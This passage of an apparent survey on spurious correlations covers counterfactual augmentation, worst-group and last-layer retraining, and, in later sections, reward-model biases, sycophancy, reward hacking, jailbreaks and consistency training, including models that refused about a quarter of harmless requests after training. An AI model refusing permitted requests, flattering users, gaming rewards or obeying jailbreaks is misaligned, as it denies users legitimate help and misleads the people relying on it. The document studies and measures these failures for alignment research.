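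The workers edited about 2,500 film reviews and a similar number of sentence pairs, at 65 cents per edit and a total cost of $10,778. The table compares models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. The LSTM, unlike BERT, had no pretraining.

| Test data | LSTM, originals only | LSTM, half edited | BERT, originals only | BERT, half edited |
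|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 80.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 59.6% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp matter most because nobody edited those texts. BERT gained less than the LSTM, perhaps because pretraining had already exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns didn't hold.

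Counterfactual editing worked less well for sentence pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited pairs improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples. If editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data, although they can still make good tests.

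Joshi and He (2021) attribute the failure to the useful features that workers leave unedited (*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*). Suppose the first sentence is "Two children are eating pizza" and the second is "Two children are eating." A worker can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. The word "two" then appears with both labels, so it looks as uninformative as a spurious feature, even though changing it to "three" would also have created a contradiction. Joshi and He show in a linear model that editing too few of the useful features can be worse than editing none. For instance, when useful and spurious features are equally informative and the edits cover a fifth of the useful signal, the model's average squared distance from the ideal predictor doubles.

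Joshi and He's experiments with RoBERTa showed the same problem. Training on pairs that workers had edited by inserting words gave 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for the same amount of unedited data. But on pairs where the edit changed a negation, accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the unedited data. Including more types of edit while keeping the number of examples at 1,400 raised accuracy on MultiNLI. More data of the same kind helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples the unedited data did better.

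The edits even strengthened the correlation between negation and contradiction, because workers often created contradictions by adding a negation. On MultiNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, training on edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for unedited data. The results may differ between reviews and sentence pairs because a review usually expresses its sentiment in several places, many of which an editor has to change, while one word can reverse the relation between two sentences.

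### Generated edits

Generative models can make larger and more varied edits than workers told to change as little as possible. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews so that they expressed the opposite sentiment but stayed similar to the originals. Training on these looser rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

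Editing an image can change Z without changing the label. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) cuts the object out of each training image and uses an image generator to fill in four new backgrounds. For Waterbirds, two of the backgrounds are land and two are water, which adds about 2,100 pictures of waterbirds on land to the original 56.

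The method first trains the encoder to give two versions of the same object similar representations and different objects dissimilar ones. The encoder can do this by ignoring the background, so the method is partly a form of removal. The classifier is then trained with extra weight on the worst groups. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over three runs. MetaShift contains cats and dogs in different settings, and this version of NICO++ contains foxes and wolves.

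| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5% | 61.3 ± 3.4% | 74.9 ± 1.8% |
| Worst-group training | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 67.1 ± 3.5% | 76.1 ± 1.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 ± 0.4% | 72.8 ± 0.6% | 87.3 ± 3.9% |
| Background swapping | 92.5 ± 0.3% | 81.7 ± 2.2% | 87.4 ± 3.8% |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the lead over last-layer retraining is smaller than the variation between runs. The MetaShift result is better evidence, though the best earlier method scored 78.3 ± 1.6% there and the test set has only 460 images. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the variance and attribute it to the quality and diversity of the generated images. On MetaShift and NICO++, the validation images come from the same new settings as the test images, so neither dataset tests performance on a completely unseen domain.

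Training the encoder on pairs seems to matter. Without that step, using the generated images only as extra training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on Waterbirds, lower than last-layer retraining achieved without any generated images.

### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training changes the objective instead of the data. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training examples by label and Z and minimise the highest average loss in any group:

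minimise over f and c: max over g of L_g.

In practice, each group has a weight q_g, and training minimises the weighted sum of the group losses. After each step, the method multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a small positive number, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, twenty steps at those losses raise the second group's weight from 50% to 88%.

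This objective can discourage reliance on Z without requiring R or the prediction to be independent of anything. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. For any rule based on digit shape and colour, the accuracies on the two groups of green images add up to at most 150%, so 75% is the highest worst-group accuracy such a rule can have, and the shape rule achieves it.

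A model that is at least 90% accurate on every group is also at least 90% accurate on any mixture of those groups. This guarantee holds if waterbirds on land become more common, but not if the birds appear against a kind of background absent from the data.

The main difficulty with worst-group training is that large networks can fit every training example. All the group losses are then close to zero, which leaves the objective almost nothing to improve, even if the model does badly on new examples from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group training needed early stopping or a stronger penalty on large weights than usual. With these, it improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on MultiNLI and two image tasks. Results can also depend on how training starts. When Yadav and colleagues skipped an initial period with equal group weights, their result on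 Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 87.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Worst-group training needs a value of Z for every training example. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) need Z only for a small sample. They train a network with ERM, discard its head and fit a new one to examples drawn equally from each group. For Waterbirds, each balanced sample has 532 images, because the smallest of the four groups in the validation data has 133. They fit heads to ten such samples, with a penalty that encourages each head to ignore most features, and then average the heads.

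This can work because the encoder may have learned the useful features even when the original head gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

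Those networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features. But the researchers found similar results when they trained networks from scratch on images that combine a simple digit with a second picture that determines the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new head predicted the label from the second picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched the label and the second picture was a car or truck, the new head could not do this.

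The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and Z is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and Z is mentions of demographic groups. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first ERM model gets wrong, and the balanced subsample discards training data until all groups are the same size.

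| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Balanced subsample | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Worst-group training | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

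Last-layer retraining roughly matches worst-group training with far fewer labels, except on MultiNLI. It takes minutes and has one main setting to tune. Compared with ERM, it lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, try to do without group labels altogether. They look for examples whose representation is closer to the average of another class than to that of their own, and treat these as the minority group. They then adjust the features to cancel the difference between groups and retrain the head. In their simplified model, where the useful feature has size 1, the spurious feature has size B and it agrees with the label with probability ρ, this identifies the minority only if

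(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

The method suits strong correlations better than weak ones, because the spurious feature needs to be only slightly larger than the useful one at 95% agreement but more than twice as large at 60%.

On the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for worst-group training. However, Li and colleagues learned the feature adjustment from validation images. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and water, so the method may benefit from this balance even though it doesn't use the group labels.

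### Are the useful features really there?

The strong results on these benchmarks don't show that retraining the head is always enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the resulting model can still rely on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves found that it only partly reduced reliance on texture. Retraining the head of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape over texture from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

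In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can learn robust features when given them as training targets. They used several robust pretrained networks, including CLIP, as teachers, and for each one trained a student with the same architecture to reproduce its representations of the training images. They then fitted linear heads to both teachers and students. The students did about as well as their teachers on new images from the training distribution, but on five variants of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. They did even worse on images of wild animals and on DomainNet.

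This is a serious problem for the idea that a better training objective for R would solve everything. It is weaker evidence against last-layer retraining, because the heads were trained only on data from the training distribution, not on a balanced sample. Also, a student that matches its teacher on the training images may differ from it on other images for many reasons.

Zhang and colleagues propose one reason, which they call feature contamination. They prove that a small network can learn a background feature that has no correlation with the label. Consider a neuron that helps to recognise label 1, and suppose that it is active on 90% of examples with that label and 10% of the others. Let the background have an average strength of 0.5 among the active examples of both classes. With equally common labels, training changes the neuron's weight on the background in proportion to

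½ × 0.9 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The weight therefore grows. In a linear network, every neuron responds to both classes, the two terms cancel and the weight doesn't grow.

The damage appears when the background changes. If the neuron adds a useful feature of 0.5 to a background of 0.5, its output is 1. If the background becomes −0.5, the sum is 0 and the useful feature is lost. A new head can change how much weight this neuron gets, but it can't recover the lost feature from the neuron's output. Waterbirds doesn't test this well, because its test images have the same two kinds of background as its training images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that broad pretraining keeps the background features but makes them easier to separate from the useful ones, which would help explain why retraining a head on a pretrained network often works.

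*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) studied how pretrained networks mix bird and background features. A linear head trained on Waterbirds on top of a frozen ImageNet network reached 60.2% worst-group accuracy. Keeping only the 100 neurons that responded most to the bird and least to the background raised this to 67.7%. Selecting neurons this way made the results worse for another network, DINOv2, apparently because its individual neurons mixed bird and background features.

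They then used background labels to learn a linear transformation that separates bird features from background features. A head trained on the main directions of the bird part reached 81.7%, close to the 82.9% of heads trained on data with balanced backgrounds, so the two kinds of features were mostly mixed linearly. These scores are not comparable with the higher ones above because the encoder never trained on Waterbirds. Linear mixing makes it hard to remove the background by deleting individual neurons, but a linear head can undo it if the head's training data show which directions are reliable. This supports retraining the head, as does the earlier success of frozen features at a new hospital in Camelyon17.

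### How the methods compare

None of these comparisons includes adversarial removal, so any judgement of whether the alternatives do better is partly indirect. On MultiNLI, worst-group training and last-layer retraining beat ERM by 12 and 9 points with BERT, while Kavak and colleagues found adversarial training 26 points below ERM with the smaller TinyBERT. The alternatives are a better first choice when a developer can name Z and label it for at least a few hundred examples. If other people will use R and must not be able to recover Z, worst-group training and last-layer retraining don't help, because neither is designed to remove Z.

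The last column gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from the comparison by Yadav and colleagues. The score for edited pairs comes from combining background swapping with worst-group training, which also needs group labels.

| Method | Needs | Guarantee | Known failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Labels Y | None for rare groups | Relies on Z when Z predicts Y | 70.8% |
| Edited pairs that change Z | A way to change Z and nothing else | Counterfactual invariance on the edited examples, if the edits are exact and the penalty is zero | Incomplete or unrealistic edits; results vary between runs | 92.5% |
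| Human edits that change Y | Paid editors | None if the edits miss useful features | Model ignores unedited useful features; edits can add new spurious clues | Not tested |
| Worst-group training | Y and Z for all training examples | Lowest accuracy on the listed groups also holds for any mixture of them | Overfits rare groups without strong regularisation; no protection against new kinds of background | 91.6% |
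| Last-layer retraining | Y and Z for a small balanced sample | None unless R contains the useful features in a usable form | Useful features missing or lost when the background changes; mixed results on medical data | 92.3% |

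## How is invariance to irrelevant features pursued in language models?

Training a chat model usually includes a stage in which a reward model scores its answers and the chat model learns to give answers that score higher. Reward models learn from choices between answers, so they can pick up spurious features just as image classifiers do. Some researchers try to make reward models ignore these features. Others train the chat model itself to ignore irrelevant cues in its prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer.

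### How length and flattery become signs of quality

To train a reward model, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. The model gives each answer a score s, and training minimises

−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected),

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose two answers are equally good, but people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the shorter one.

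The next stage can turn this small bias into a large one. The developer trains the chat model to maximise

E[s] − β KL(new model ‖ original model),

where the second term keeps the model close to its starting point. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(s/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of 58. A chat model that used to give each answer half the time would now give the longer one 98% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this happening in real systems, where training on the reward greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the human data.

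Agreement can become a sign of quality in the same way if people prefer answers that flatter them or support what they already believe. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that collecting more data doesn't help, because the bias is in the labels. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the labels were right and only the mix of backgrounds was unbalanced.

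Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model judged answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those judgements still gave sycophancy a positive weight. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all five reward models it tested favoured agreeing with the user, although this bias was much weaker in the four newer models than in the oldest.

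### Penalising dependence on a known feature

Wang and colleagues want an answer's score to be counterfactually invariant to its length, or to another feature Z. But it is hard to write a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that differs in nothing else. They therefore settle for independence, which they acknowledge is only a necessary condition. Their method sorts answers into bins by Z and minimises

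−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin i, scores in bin j),

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. One version compares all the answers in each bin, which is marginal invariance. The other compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected ones, which is conditional.

In their sycophancy experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the better answer in 80% of training pairs and the worse answer in the rest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

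The paper's causal graph implies marginal invariance, but the conditional penalty worked better, probably because the experiment doesn't match the graph. The researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was better, so the label determined Z, as in Colored MNIST, and conditional invariance was the appropriate goal. The experiment is also a narrow test of sycophancy, because the user in these prompts suggested the correct answer. It measured how often the model repeats a phrase, not whether it endorses errors.

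The marginal penalty sometimes worked better than the conditional one. In a test on film reviews, where every positive training review mentioned a particular topic, average accuracy on reviews with that topic was 73.9% for the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the marginal penalty and 57.6% with the conditional penalty. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy from between 59% and 79% to at least 94%. Both also gave a better trade-off between length and quality than subtracting points for length.

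Wang and colleagues tested each penalty only on the feature it penalised, so their tests leave out a risk that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes. Reward models have several biases, and when a developer corrects one, such as length bias, the chat model may exploit another. Sycophancy and confident wording are the most likely substitutes for length.

Other methods change the reward model's representation. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses an adversary, as DANN does, to remove information about the prompt type from the representation, and reports better accuracy on out-of-distribution examples. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the representation into causal and non-causal parts, which made scores less sensitive to length and to sycophantic openings.

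### Training on edited answers

A penalty on Z requires someone to name Z first. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having a large language model list the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, much as classifiers learn from reviews that people have edited to reverse the sentiment.

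The method also creates ties by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. For example, the reward model might see a long and a short answer about photosynthesis under a question about mortgages. Both are useless, so they should get the same score despite their different lengths. With d for the difference between two scores, training minimises

−Σ log σ(d), over pairs with a better answer

− (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], over ties.

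Each tie adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2.

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table shows results for reward models that compare answers in pairs and are built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | Srivastava and colleagues |
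|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Part of the gain probably came from the model that wrote the edits, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead, the lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

Srivastava and colleagues tested their method beyond its training edits using reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Their method did best on 21 of them. However, its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on the unchanged benchmark, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead over RRM came from being more accurate in general.

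The ties are meant to produce something close to counterfactual invariance, but only for irrelevant answers. A network could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic and still give longer answers higher scores when both are on topic. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also strengthens a useful signal instead of removing spurious ones. It measures how well an answer matches the prompt's intent and uses this measure in training, which raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

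### Consistency training

Pairs of inputs that differ only in the irrelevant feature are much easier to make when that feature is in the prompt. A developer can take a question X and create X′ by adding a cue, such as "I think the answer is B". Consistency training teaches the chat model to respond to X′ as it would to X, so it aims directly at counterfactual invariance to the cue. It doesn't require correct answers, because the model's own response to X is the target.

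Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, match outputs. The original model answers X, and training then minimises −log P(that answer | X′). Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare this with matching internal activations, which means minimising

‖R(X′) − R₀(X)‖²,

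averaged over layers and words. Here R is the vector the model computes at a given layer and word, and R₀ is the same vector in the original model. They apply the loss only to the text after the cue, because training on every position was unstable.

They also tested both methods on jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story or role-play so that the model doesn't refuse it. They trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks. The first two columns of results cover sycophancy, and the last two cover jailbreaks. They chose the harmless requests to resemble jailbreaks.

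| Model | Avoids user's wrong answer | Accuracy without a cue | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Matching activations | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Matching outputs | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Matching activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
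| Matching outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

Matching activations and matching outputs reduced sycophancy equally well on Gemma. On Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with, matching activations made no clear difference to sycophancy. Matching outputs stopped far more jailbreaks than matching activations did, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests.

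The two methods change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model to match outputs, its activations on X and X′ moved further apart. A cue can therefore stop affecting a model's answers while still affecting its activations.

Fine-tuning a model on fixed answers can also damage other abilities. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model generate its own answers to X′ during training, while a frozen copy that sees X scores each word. On average across three models, this reduced the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on fixed answers reduced it to 11.2%. For one of the models, training on fixed answers lowered scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept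 scores within about 7 points of the original model's.

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Sycophancy rose by 18.8 percentage points with activation matching and 10.0 with output matching, probably because the models' answers to the clean prompts were already sycophantic. The same methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by about 50 points, but had no consistent effect on models trained to rely on spurious correlations in restaurant reviews.

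### Does the training carry over to other cues?

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on one kind of cue, an answer suggested by the user, and tested it on new tasks with that cue and eight others. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For the trained cue, this difference fell from 23% to 3%. For the other eight, it fell from 43% to 27% on average, compared with 38% for a control model trained on its own answers without cues. The model remained almost as likely to change its judgement when two options swapped places, perhaps because that prompt has no extra text to ignore.

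Han and colleagues tested sycophancy on new questions with the same kind of cue, which is an easier test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that output matching on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. But methods that match internal states worsened the distressed responses that some models give after a user repeatedly rejects their work.

The most careful comparison so far, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), is less encouraging. It compares four methods for training two small models on the same data: output matching, activation matching, attention-pattern matching, and a reinforcement learning method that makes the suggested answer equally likely with and without the cue. All four reduced reliance on the trained cue but had a weaker effect on five other kinds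 of cue. For Llama, output matching barely changed reliance on those other cues.

The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared. During training, the cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. For every method, most of the remaining errors depended on the same few attention heads as before training. Resetting those heads to the values they had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of these errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

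Their most important finding is that training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. They tested this on questions that the models got wrong without help, suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards, they followed both far less often.

A model that ignores every user suggestion satisfies counterfactual invariance, since it gives the same answer with and without one. But a user's suggestion is sometimes evidence, so it resembles negation in MultiNLI more than the background of a bird photograph. Gupta and colleagues tried correcting the training targets when the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the effect on wrong suggestions too. They point to other work that may do better by rewarding correct answers whether the suggestion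 is right or wrong.

Models can also become consistent in useless ways. After training with the reinforcement learning method, the Gemma model answered D on 54% of questions without a cue, which made it look resistant to suggestions of A, B or C. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a similar problem. Rewarding a model only for using the same tone towards opposing political positions led it to hedge or refuse, while rewarding it only for being equally helpful led it to argue uncritically for whatever the user asked. Training with both rewards prevented both behaviours.

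### Removing a direction inside the model

If a model represents sycophancy as a direction in its activations, a developer could erase that direction with the linear methods described earlier. *One Bias After Another* finds that simple linear corrections work poorly for sycophancy in reward models that are already trained, because the sycophancy direction overlaps with the one that carries the reward. Removing the sycophancy direction therefore also removes useful information about quality.

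It may be better to act during training, before the model has learned to rely on the direction. Irpan and colleagues mention two earlier methods. One uses a linear classifier to detect sycophancy inside a reward model and lowers the reward accordingly. The other adds a sycophancy vector to the chat model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to strengthen that direction in the model.

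A third option is to project out the unwanted feature's direction during fine-tuning and restore it afterwards. Suppose a model's output is ap + bg, where p is the intended feature, g is the unwanted one, and the weights a and b start at zero. In the fine-tuning data, p and g are always equal, and the output should equal p. Ordinary training raises both weights to ½, so on a new input with p = 1 and g = −1 the output is 0 instead of 1. If the developer projects out g during training, b stays at zero and a rises to 1, so the output on the new input is correct even after g is restored.

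This works only if the projection removes every usable trace of g. If the model also encodes g in a second direction that the developer missed, training gives half the weight to that copy, and the output on the new input is 0 again. Like linear erasure, the method targets linear dependence on a concept and doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance.
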